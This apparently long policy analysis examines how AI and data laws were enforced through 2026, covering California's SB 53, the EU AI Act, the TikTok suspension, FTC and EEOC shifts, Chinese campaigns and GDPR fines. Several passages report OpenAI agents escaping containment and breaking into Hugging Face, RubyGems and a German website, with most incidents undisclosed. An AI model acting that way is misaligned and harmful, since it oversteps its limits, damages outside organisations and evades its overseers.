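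A binding 2025 agreement may give California another claim. Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring that year on condition that the company make security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

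Bonta and eight other lawyers put their names to the complaint and filed it within seven weeks of the September subpoena. This suggests that the state had enough staff and will to act, and that it probably left SB 53 out of the caption because the statute fit the facts poorly. California could still act under older, broader laws, but these give developers little advance guidance on which safeguards are adequate, and a court may take years to decide.

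### A safety standard that OpenAI wrote

An earlier case fit the wording of SB 53 much better. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework required at that level.

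These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need them, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI had explained this reading of the framework in a safety report it released with the model.

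Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release. It also questioned whether OpenAI could know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

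The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may have doubted that it could win, or may still be working on the case.

Any case would have been difficult, because OpenAI had written the rule, chosen the tests that decided whether it applied, and interpreted the results. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, but that requirement does not cover a company's framework. A developer can also change its framework, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI could apparently have rewritten the disputed passage on the day of the release and published the change weeks later without breaking the law.

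This arrangement also discourages precise promises. A developer that commits to three named safeguards before each high-risk release gives the attorney general specific commitments to check. If it promises only "appropriate measures", it is much harder to catch in a violation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

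There is still a reasonable argument for letting companies write the standards, because they have much of the relevant expertise and a detailed rule that legislators wrote in 2025 could have been obsolete by 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's approach on roughly these grounds, but they pair it with government bodies that can verify what companies claim. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the only public checking came from an advocacy group that read OpenAI's documents.

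The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it deploys a new model. This allegation should be easier to settle than the first, because an official can check whether a document exists without deciding how autonomous a model is.

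### Whether the EU's AI Act covers testing

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after the summer's break-ins, but that some lawyers say the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If this exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Office can regulate the finished model but not the experiments that produced it.

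The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that reach another company's servers are operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

Article 55 gives the Office a better argument. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. The reference to development would be odd if all work before release were exempt. A provider could reply that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that the provider must then consider any risks left over from how it built the model.

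The answer may also depend on which model escaped. California says in its complaint that the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. If the Commission can treat these versions as updates to a model that OpenAI already sells in Europe, OpenAI's duties for that model were already in force. The exemption is a stronger defence for an entirely new model.

Even a favourable ruling on scope might not lead to a fine. The break-in happened in July 2026, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish a failure that ended before then. The Commission would have a stronger case if the same weaknesses persisted into August.

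### A year of duties without penalties

The EU phased in its AI rules, which delayed their enforcement. During the one-year grace period, the AI Office could only engage informally with providers of general-purpose models, as Christoph describes. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In a year like this, companies can find out what regulators expect, and officials can see how companies interpret the rules, before a mistake becomes expensive. Because the duties are already law, a company's customers can also require compliance in their contracts.

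Providers have more reason to ignore the duties during a grace period when compliance is a recurring expense than when it is a one-time expense. Suppose compliance costs a provider €30 million and the grace period lasts a year. If that is a yearly expense, such as outside testing of each new model, skipping it saves the full €30 million. If it is a one-time expense, such as building a documentation system, the provider still has to pay later, so waiting a year saves only about €2.7 million at a 10% discount rate. Grace periods should therefore weaken compliance less for duties that require an initial investment than for those that require continual work.

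South Korea's AI Basic Act also began with a grace period. It took effect on 22 January 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for breaches such as failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. Unlike the EU's grace period, which had an end date set in legislation, South Korea's was open-ended, so companies could not be sure in 2026 that fines would begin in January 2027. This matters little to a large developer, because a $20,000 fine would hardly affect its decisions.

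### Postponing the duties themselves

The EU postponed the duties as well as the penalties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, will start in August 2028.

The main argument for the postponement was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and adequate human oversight. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into specifications, and a company that follows the specifications is legally presumed to comply. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. Without the standards, a company could spend heavily on a compliance system and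 then have to rebuild it. Small companies would probably find this hardest because they can't afford to build the system twice.

Enforcement would also have started badly, because most EU countries still lacked some of the required authorities in June 2026. Companies in the better-prepared countries might have faced inspections while competitors elsewhere had no authority to inspect them. A regulator that brings its first cases under unclear rules also risks losing them, which would weaken it in later cases.

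According to Christoph, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have made the new start date depend on whether standards and the organisations that certify systems were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for some of the rules. A conditional date avoids making companies wait longer than necessary. But companies help to write the standards, and those that benefit from a delay would have had a reason to work slowly. A fixed date removes that incentive, though the standards may not be ready by then.

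Delay harms the people the rules are meant to protect. A job applicant rejected by a badly tested system in early 2027 won't have the protections due under the original timetable. Delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, because they have paid for compliance while their competitors have not.

Postponing a deadline may also make the next one less believable. Suppose a company can prepare early for €10 million or in a last-minute rush for €15 million. If it is certain that the deadline will hold, it prepares early. If it sees a 50% chance of another long postponement, waiting has an expected cost of only €7.5 million. With these invented figures, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of postponement is above one in three. Each delay makes it more reasonable to expect another, and a company that has waited can truthfully tell legislators that it isn't ready.

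A late start date can give legislators time to reopen a law, as it did in Colorado. In May 2024 the state passed an act requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, starting on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately urged legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the start date to 30 June 2026 to give themselves another chance. Companies that opposed the duties had good reason to spend money on lobbying instead of compliance, since successful lobbying could make the compliance work unnecessary.

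Extra time helps only if agencies and standards bodies use it. New York City's hiring law was due to apply from January 2023, but the city postponed enforcement twice, until July, while it finished the detailed rules. Two years later, the responsible agency still had no expertise in AI.

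## Political decisions about what to enforce

A company that clearly breaks a law can still face no penalty because officials decide not to bring a case, even when the agency has enough staff and evidence to act. Many of these decisions are routine, since no agency can pursue every violation it knows of. Others are political, as when a president doesn't want a particular law enforced. American courts rarely review either kind.

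### When a court can review a decision not to act

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading American case, the Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and they sued when it refused. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether it would win a case and whether the case is the best use of its staff, and that it knows more about both than a judge does. The Court also reasoned that an agency isn't using coercive power against anyone when it does nothing.

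Congress can override this presumption by writing a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether a judge could step in if an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or if it adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. A blanket refusal to enforce a statute could be such a policy.

Whoever sues must still show that the refusal injured them. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest, arguing that the guidelines cost them money. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing to sue. Opponents of lax AI enforcement would often have the same difficulty, because a law against catastrophic risk protects the public at large, and any one person would struggle to show an injury before a catastrophe happens.

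Complainants in the EU have somewhat more recourse when a regulator declines to act. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), a competition case, an EU court held that the European Commission may set priorities and reject complaints of little importance to the EU as a whole. But the Commission must examine each complaint carefully and give reasons, which a court can review. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice gave data protection authorities similar freedom, holding that they don't have to impose a fine for a breach if none is needed to remedy it.

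The AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but it doesn't say that the Office must then open a case. If the courts apply the competition-law rule to the AI Act, these companies could demand that the Office explain why it didn't act, but they probably couldn't demand that it impose a penalty.

### The law against TikTok

The best-documented case of a government choosing to suspend a technology law involves a social media app rather than AI. In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. A company that broke the law risked a penalty of $5,000 for each user it helped reach the app. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a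 sale was well under way.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline in the United States the next evening and returned on 19 January, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised that companies keeping it running would face no liability. On 20 January he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not certify to Congress that a sale was in progress, and no sale was far enough along for him to do so. Further orders in April, June and September kept enforcement suspended for about a year, until a group of investors including Oracle took over most of TikTok's American business in January 2026.

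Companies differed in how much they trusted the promise. Oracle and Akamai, which helped to host and deliver TikTok, restored their services before Trump had signed anything. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. In July 2025, her department released, under freedom of information law, the letters it had sent to about ten companies. In them, it told the companies that they had not violated the act and that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. Bondi argued that the president had this power because a sudden shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs.

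The letters probably would not protect the companies in court. The federal government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a later administration could sue the companies until at least January 2030. The legal scholar Zachary Price argued in 2017 that people who rely on official promises of non-enforcement should generally expect no protection from the courts. The companies' best defence would be that it is unfair to punish them for conduct the Justice Department told them in writing was lawful. Courts have sometimes accepted that argument, but rarely when the statute was as clear as this one.

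An app store that served 100 million TikTok users risked $500 billion in penalties, so even a one-in-1,000 chance of paying would have had an expected cost of $500 million. Apple and Google must have thought the chance was far lower, or they may have worried more about defying a president who wanted the app back. Either way, they behaved as if the ban no longer existed, which makes this a much clearer case of de facto legalization than New York City's hiring law.

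The delay until February suggests that large companies distinguish between a politician's promise and a signed letter from the department that would have to sue them. Most AI laws carry much smaller penalties, so companies might need less reassurance before ignoring those laws.

Companies can also misjudge what officials have promised. For example, a chip seller that took the 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule as permission to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries would have overlooked older licensing rules that still applied.

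### Federal AI enforcement under Trump

The United States has no general federal AI law, so agencies have used older ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases at once, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and one against Rytr, a writing tool.

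Rytr had a feature that could generate a detailed product review from a few words, adding information the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that this gave people the means to flood the internet with fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer such a feature. The two Republican commissioners dissented, objecting that the complaint didn't identify any fake review that someone had posted.

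In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review the previous administration's investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December. It said the complaint had not met the legal test for an unfair or deceptive practice and that the order held back innovation without a clear benefit to consumers.

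The legal objection is serious, since the tool also had lawful uses, and the dissenters had raised it before Trump's election. Politics still mattered, because the commission's membership changed between the two decisions while the facts did not. Companies that settle an AI case now have some reason to hope that a later administration will release them from the settlement.

The FTC still brought some AI cases in 2025. It acted against Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text, and against Air AI, which it accused of deceiving small businesses about their likely earnings. It also ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. Its priorities moved towards false advertising and child safety, and away from holding toolmakers responsible for what their customers might do.

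Federal officials made a sharper change in discrimination law. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but rejects one group more often than another. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, such a practice is illegal unless the employer can show that the job requires it. Even then, the employer can lose if there is a less discriminatory alternative. This rule suits cases about hiring software because a rejected applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

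In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. He argued in the order that disparate-impact liability treats unequal results as proof of discrimination and so pressures employers to consider race when they hire. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close the remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. Title VII didn't change, and applicants can still sue employers on their own.

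Without federal enforcement, employers covered by New York City's hiring law have less reason to hide a bad audit result, but also less reason to replace the audited software.

The administration has also tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's stated reasons were that 50 different sets of rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups; that some states were regulating conduct beyond their borders; and that some laws could force developers to make their models' answers less truthful. The order also said that heavy regulation would hurt the United States in its competition with other countries.

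The results have been limited. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI act, arguing that the act's rules on discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one the following month, but its governor and legislators had wanted changes since 2024, so it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed. California and New York continued their enforcement efforts. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and New York's attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November.

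A president can suspend a federal law by telling officials not to enforce it, but to stop a state from enforcing its own law, the administration has to persuade a court, Congress or the state itself.

### The AI Office from August to December

The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Beforehand, it told providers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because its technical dialogues with them would continue. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

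Researchers and civil society groups feared that this would go on too long. In a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, they argued that the law's credibility depended on officials using penalties where appropriate. Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By her estimate, that period ends between early November 2026 and early February 2027.

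The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen asked them how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

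Virkkunen said some providers of advanced models received no request because the Office had already been in close contact with them. Cornelißen said the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal talks. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since a formal request is most useful against a company that won't talk. But the Commission would not say whether it had sent a request to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations that summer.

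On 7 September the Commission said it was looking into another incident, from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on that incident. Four days later, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages, in May. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had never filed the report the AI Act required for that attack.

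A missing report is easy to prove, so it would make a good first case for an office with few investigators. But the attack and the Hugging Face break-in both happened before 2 August, so the Commission would probably have to argue that OpenAI's failure to report the attack continued after that date.

The Commission's public statements became tougher before its formal actions did. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. The following week, journalists asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of frontier models. A spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

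Some members of the European Parliament were not reassured. Axel Voss, a German conservative from von der Leyen's party, said the Commission was responding too slowly to the security risks of AI and called its implementation of the AI Act inadequate, according to Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026). Brando Benifei, a centre-left member who helped negotiate the act, told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers it needed but lacked political backing, money and expertise. Their criticism is hard to dismiss as party politics because they come from rival political groups.

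OpenAI and Anthropic had by then given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. In an October interview, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). She also suggested that developers' warnings about dangerous AI might be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it.

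The act's scientific panel of independent experts contributed questions for the two companies after meeting Virkkunen on 9 October. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news article summarised in Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

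Asking for every escape was a good choice, because California accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only about a third of its incidents. An incomplete list could by itself lead to a fine, even if the AI Act turns out not to cover testing before a model's release.

Bloomberg reported that by early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation, an order to change a model or a fine.

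This pace is slow for a response to hacking by AI agents, but normal for the Commission. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, about four months after the largest platforms' duties began. An AI Act case opened in December or January would come four to six months after the new powers began. But in November a group of non-profits and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with every step the law allows, from testing the models to fines and removal from the market.

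### How much trade pressure has mattered

The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act during a dispute with Washington over the EU's digital laws. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. Most developers of the most advanced models are American, so a serious AI Act case would probably provoke a similar reaction.

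The US had made a more specific threat in December 2025, when its Trade Representative's office said it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued to penalise American ones. The companies it named included the French AI developer Mistral.

Trade concerns have also delayed a penalty before. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology business when the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, according to news reports. The Commission was then waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

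No comparable evidence has emerged about the AI Office. Fear of retaliation could explain its slow start, but there are other good explanations. The office had preferred dialogue since 2025, only about half of its 145 staff worked in the two enforcement teams, and lawyers disagreed about whether the act covered the summer's incidents. For these reasons, it might have moved just as slowly against a European company.

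The Commission also fined Google days before gaining its AI powers, sent binding requests for information to the two best-known American AI companies, and talked publicly about recalling models, all of which a frightened regulator might have avoided. But requests for information place little burden on the companies, so ordering changes to an American model or fining its developer would be stronger evidence that the Commission is not afraid to act.

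The American midterm elections in November 2026 offered a rough test of whether fear of Trump had been holding the Commission back. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the EU renewed its push for global AI rules in the hope that a weakened Trump would find them harder to resist, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The news that the Commission was preparing formal investigations came about a month later. That timing is consistent with fear of Trump having delayed the investigations, but also with officials simply needing November to read the replies to questions they had sent in October.

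Trade pressure is a plausible but unproven influence on the Office's choices. Better evidence could come from inside the Commission, for example if staff testified that trade officials had blocked a case they recommended. Outsiders could also compare how the Office treats American, Chinese and European developers after similar breaches, but it has too few cases for that so far.

### China's enforcement campaigns

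In China, political leaders are more likely to speed up enforcement than to suspend it. The government regularly runs campaigns in which it names a problem, moves officials onto it for a few months, and publishes the results. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included unregistered AI services, missing labels on AI-generated content, and apps that make fake nude images. By June the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content.

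A campaign can also overcome years of inaction against powerful companies. China has had a competition law since 2008 but for years hardly used it against its big internet platforms. This changed in late 2020, after Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. The competition authority opened an investigation of Alibaba on 24 December and fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) 107 days later. The AI Office took about as long to move from its first information requests to reported preparations for a formal case.

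China's central competition bureau had only a few dozen staff when it fined Alibaba. It was able to act quickly because it had the leadership's support and Alibaba accepted the fine without going to court. That lack of resistance is also a danger, because when companies are afraid to appeal, nobody corrects the regulator's mistakes.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as a cycle of long leniency, sudden crackdown and renewed leniency. The crackdown that began in 2020 wiped more than $1 trillion from the market value of Chinese technology companies, and the government later tried to win investors back. Enforcement campaigns also encourage officials to pursue whatever they can count. The number of deleted posts measures how active the internet regulator was, but not how many illegal AI services it missed.

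The effects of an enforcement campaign may fade once officials move on. Benjamin van Rooij, who studied Chinese pollution enforcement, concluded in 2006 that campaigns brought quick results that were hard to sustain. A simple example shows why companies might stop complying between campaigns. Suppose compliance costs a company 1 million yuan a year and the fine for a violation is 6 million. If the regulator inspects a random fifth of companies each year, the expected penalty is 1.2 million yuan a year, so complying every year is cheaper. If the regulator instead announces a campaign every fifth year and inspects every company only then, the average number of inspections is the same, but a company can save money by complying only in campaign years.

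Gaps between enforcement campaigns, like grace periods, should reduce compliance least for duties that a company meets only once, such as registering an algorithm, because the company has little to gain from undoing the work later.

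## Imposing fines and collecting them

An agency that imposes a fine may wait years for the money or never receive it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the longest record of penalties against AI companies. Since May 2018 it has governed how organisations use personal data, including to train AI models. National authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

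### Why the large cases went to Ireland

Suppose a user in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority about a company with its European headquarters in Dublin. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for that company throughout the EU. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and can't agree with the Irish authority, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities are represented, settles the dispute. The Irish authority then issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in the Irish courts.

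This system spares companies from dealing with some 30 regulators at once. It also gave the Irish authority many of the largest cases, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple chose Ireland for their European headquarters, partly for tax reasons, as the news site PPC Land explains.

Cases can stall at every stage. National authorities follow different procedural rules, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald says in *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* that this slows cooperation. Authorities can also disagree about the outcome. Several objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the Board required a much higher fine. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021, and the company's appeal was still pending in April 2026.

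In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of users' location data. The inquiry opened in February 2020 and covered Google's conduct up to that month, so the fine came more than six years later.

Simple complaints can end much sooner, and there is no good figure for the typical duration. The Austrian privacy group noyb reported in *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) that more than 85% of its 800-odd cases were still undecided, and that 470 complaints had been pending for over 18 months. The group tends to pursue large companies and disputed legal questions, so its cases probably take longer than most.

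### How many cases end in a fine

noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) uses the Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023. It counts both complaints and investigations that authorities started themselves, and calculates what share of them led to a fine. The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, with Ireland at 0.26%.

The average doesn't show how often authorities ignored violations, because some complaints are unfounded, and an authority can settle others or order a company to change its practices without fining it. noyb contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets. But speeding is easier to prove because a camera records it, while an investigator has to work out what a company did with someone's data.

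Some authorities say they need more money to decide cases faster. noyb replies that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. Portugal's experience suggests that procedure can matter as much as money. Its authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, worth €47,000 in total. According to PPC Land's summary of the authority's annual report, companies have to submit original documents on paper, which staff then scan and return. The authority has proposed a law to change this.

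Workloads are also rising. Ireland's authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), noyb says it complained to the European Commission that budget cuts had paralysed Austria's authority.

### Ireland's uncollected billions

By 20 April 2026, Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in GDPR fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to a Data Protection Commission table. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put total fines at about €4.5 billion after the Google decision, with barely €20 million paid.

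Almost all the unpaid money is under appeal. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the authority can't collect while an appeal is pending. The April table lists 12 fines above €1 million, and companies have appealed 11 of them. The exception is a €17 million fine on Meta from 2022, which accounts for about 85% of all the money collected. The authority has collected 20 of the 23 smaller fines, which were mostly on public bodies and Irish organisations.

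The 0.5% therefore mainly reflects delay. If the courts uphold the large fines, the share will rise sharply. But a company has good reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. At a 10% discount rate, postponing Meta's largest fine, €1.2 billion, by one year is worth about €109 million unless a court adds interest, and few lawsuits cost nearly that much.

The AI Office should have less trouble collecting from companies with European assets. A company that appeals a European Commission fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

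### Deadlines from 2027

A new EU regulation sets time limits for cross-border GDPR investigations. According to heise online's *EU Member States Approve Faster Cross-Border Data Protection Procedures*, authorities have 15 months for an ordinary case, with one extension of up to 12 months for the most complex ones. They have 12 months for cases under a new simplified procedure. The regulation also standardises the criteria for accepting a complaint. Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, expects this to make the process more predictable.

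Under these limits, Ireland would have had to finish its Google inquiry by about May 2022. But the rules apply only to cases that authorities open after 2 April 2027, as the lawyer Thomas points out, so they won't clear the existing backlog. They also don't shorten appeals. By April 2026, WhatsApp's appeal had lasted more than twice as long as the longest investigation the regulation allows.

### What six years of delay are worth

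Suppose an unlawful product earns a company €20 million a year in profit, and the company is certain to pay a €100 million fine eventually. The table shows what the profit and the fine are worth today at a 10% discount rate.

| What happens | Profit, value today | Fine, value today | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company stops sales and pays after 1 year | €18 million | €91 million | Loss of €73 million |
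| Company stops sales and pays after 3 years | €50 million | €75 million | Loss of €25 million |
| Company stops sales and pays after 6 years | €87 million | €56 million | Gain of €31 million |
| Regulator stops sales after 1 year; company pays after 6 | €18 million | €56 million | Loss of €38 million |

If the case lasts six years, the company comes out ahead even though it was always certain to pay the fine. The fine would have to be about €154 million to cancel the gain.

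Most of this gain comes from the extra years of sales. Without discounting, the company would earn €120 million, pay €100 million and keep €20 million. Charging interest on late fines would therefore solve only part of the problem. An early order to stop selling the product makes the violation unprofitable even if the fine comes just as late.

Companies often change a product before a case ends, which reduces the gain. Google had already changed several of its data practices by the time Ireland fined it, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

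### Clearview AI and the fines nobody can collect

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photos of faces from public websites and social media. Its software converts each face into a set of numbers so that police can upload a picture of a stranger and find other photos of the same person. The company claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that France imposed a further penalty in May 2023 because the company had not paid the first. In September 2024 the Netherlands fined it another €30.5 million. According to noyb, the EU fines total roughly €100 million, and Clearview has ignored them without challenging any in court.

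Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. European authorities reject this, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview's chief legal officer also called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update, and so far that has proved right in practice. An authority can ask a local court to seize a company's bank account or property, but Clearview appears to have none in Europe. American courts could reach its assets, but they generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

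Even delivering a decision can be difficult. The GDPR requires companies like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview hasn't done so. According to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, the Greek authority failed to serve its decision on the company.

Authorities have had more leverage over Clearview's potential customers. Sweden's regulator fined the police in 2021 for using the software, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it was illegal. The Dutch authority is also considering penalising Clearview's directors personally, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

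In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Austrian law allows criminal penalties for some data protection violations, so the managers could face jail, particularly if they travelled to Europe. noyb reported no charges in the following ten months.

Clearview has fought one European regulator in court, Britain's Information Commissioner, who fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December.

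One issue is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour or only helps its clients do so. Another is whether working for foreign police and security agencies puts it outside British data protection law. The charity Privacy International, which has intervened in the case, argues that only governments can claim that exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

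Clearview AI argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). In 2022 its chief executive at the time said it couldn't tell which people in its database lived in France. If it can't identify British residents either, fully obeying a British deletion order might mean deleting almost everything. But winning the appeal wouldn't give the commissioner a way to force an American company to delete its data or pay a fine.

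In the United States, where courts can reach Clearview's assets, a federal appeals court threw out a class settlement over the photos in July 2026, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

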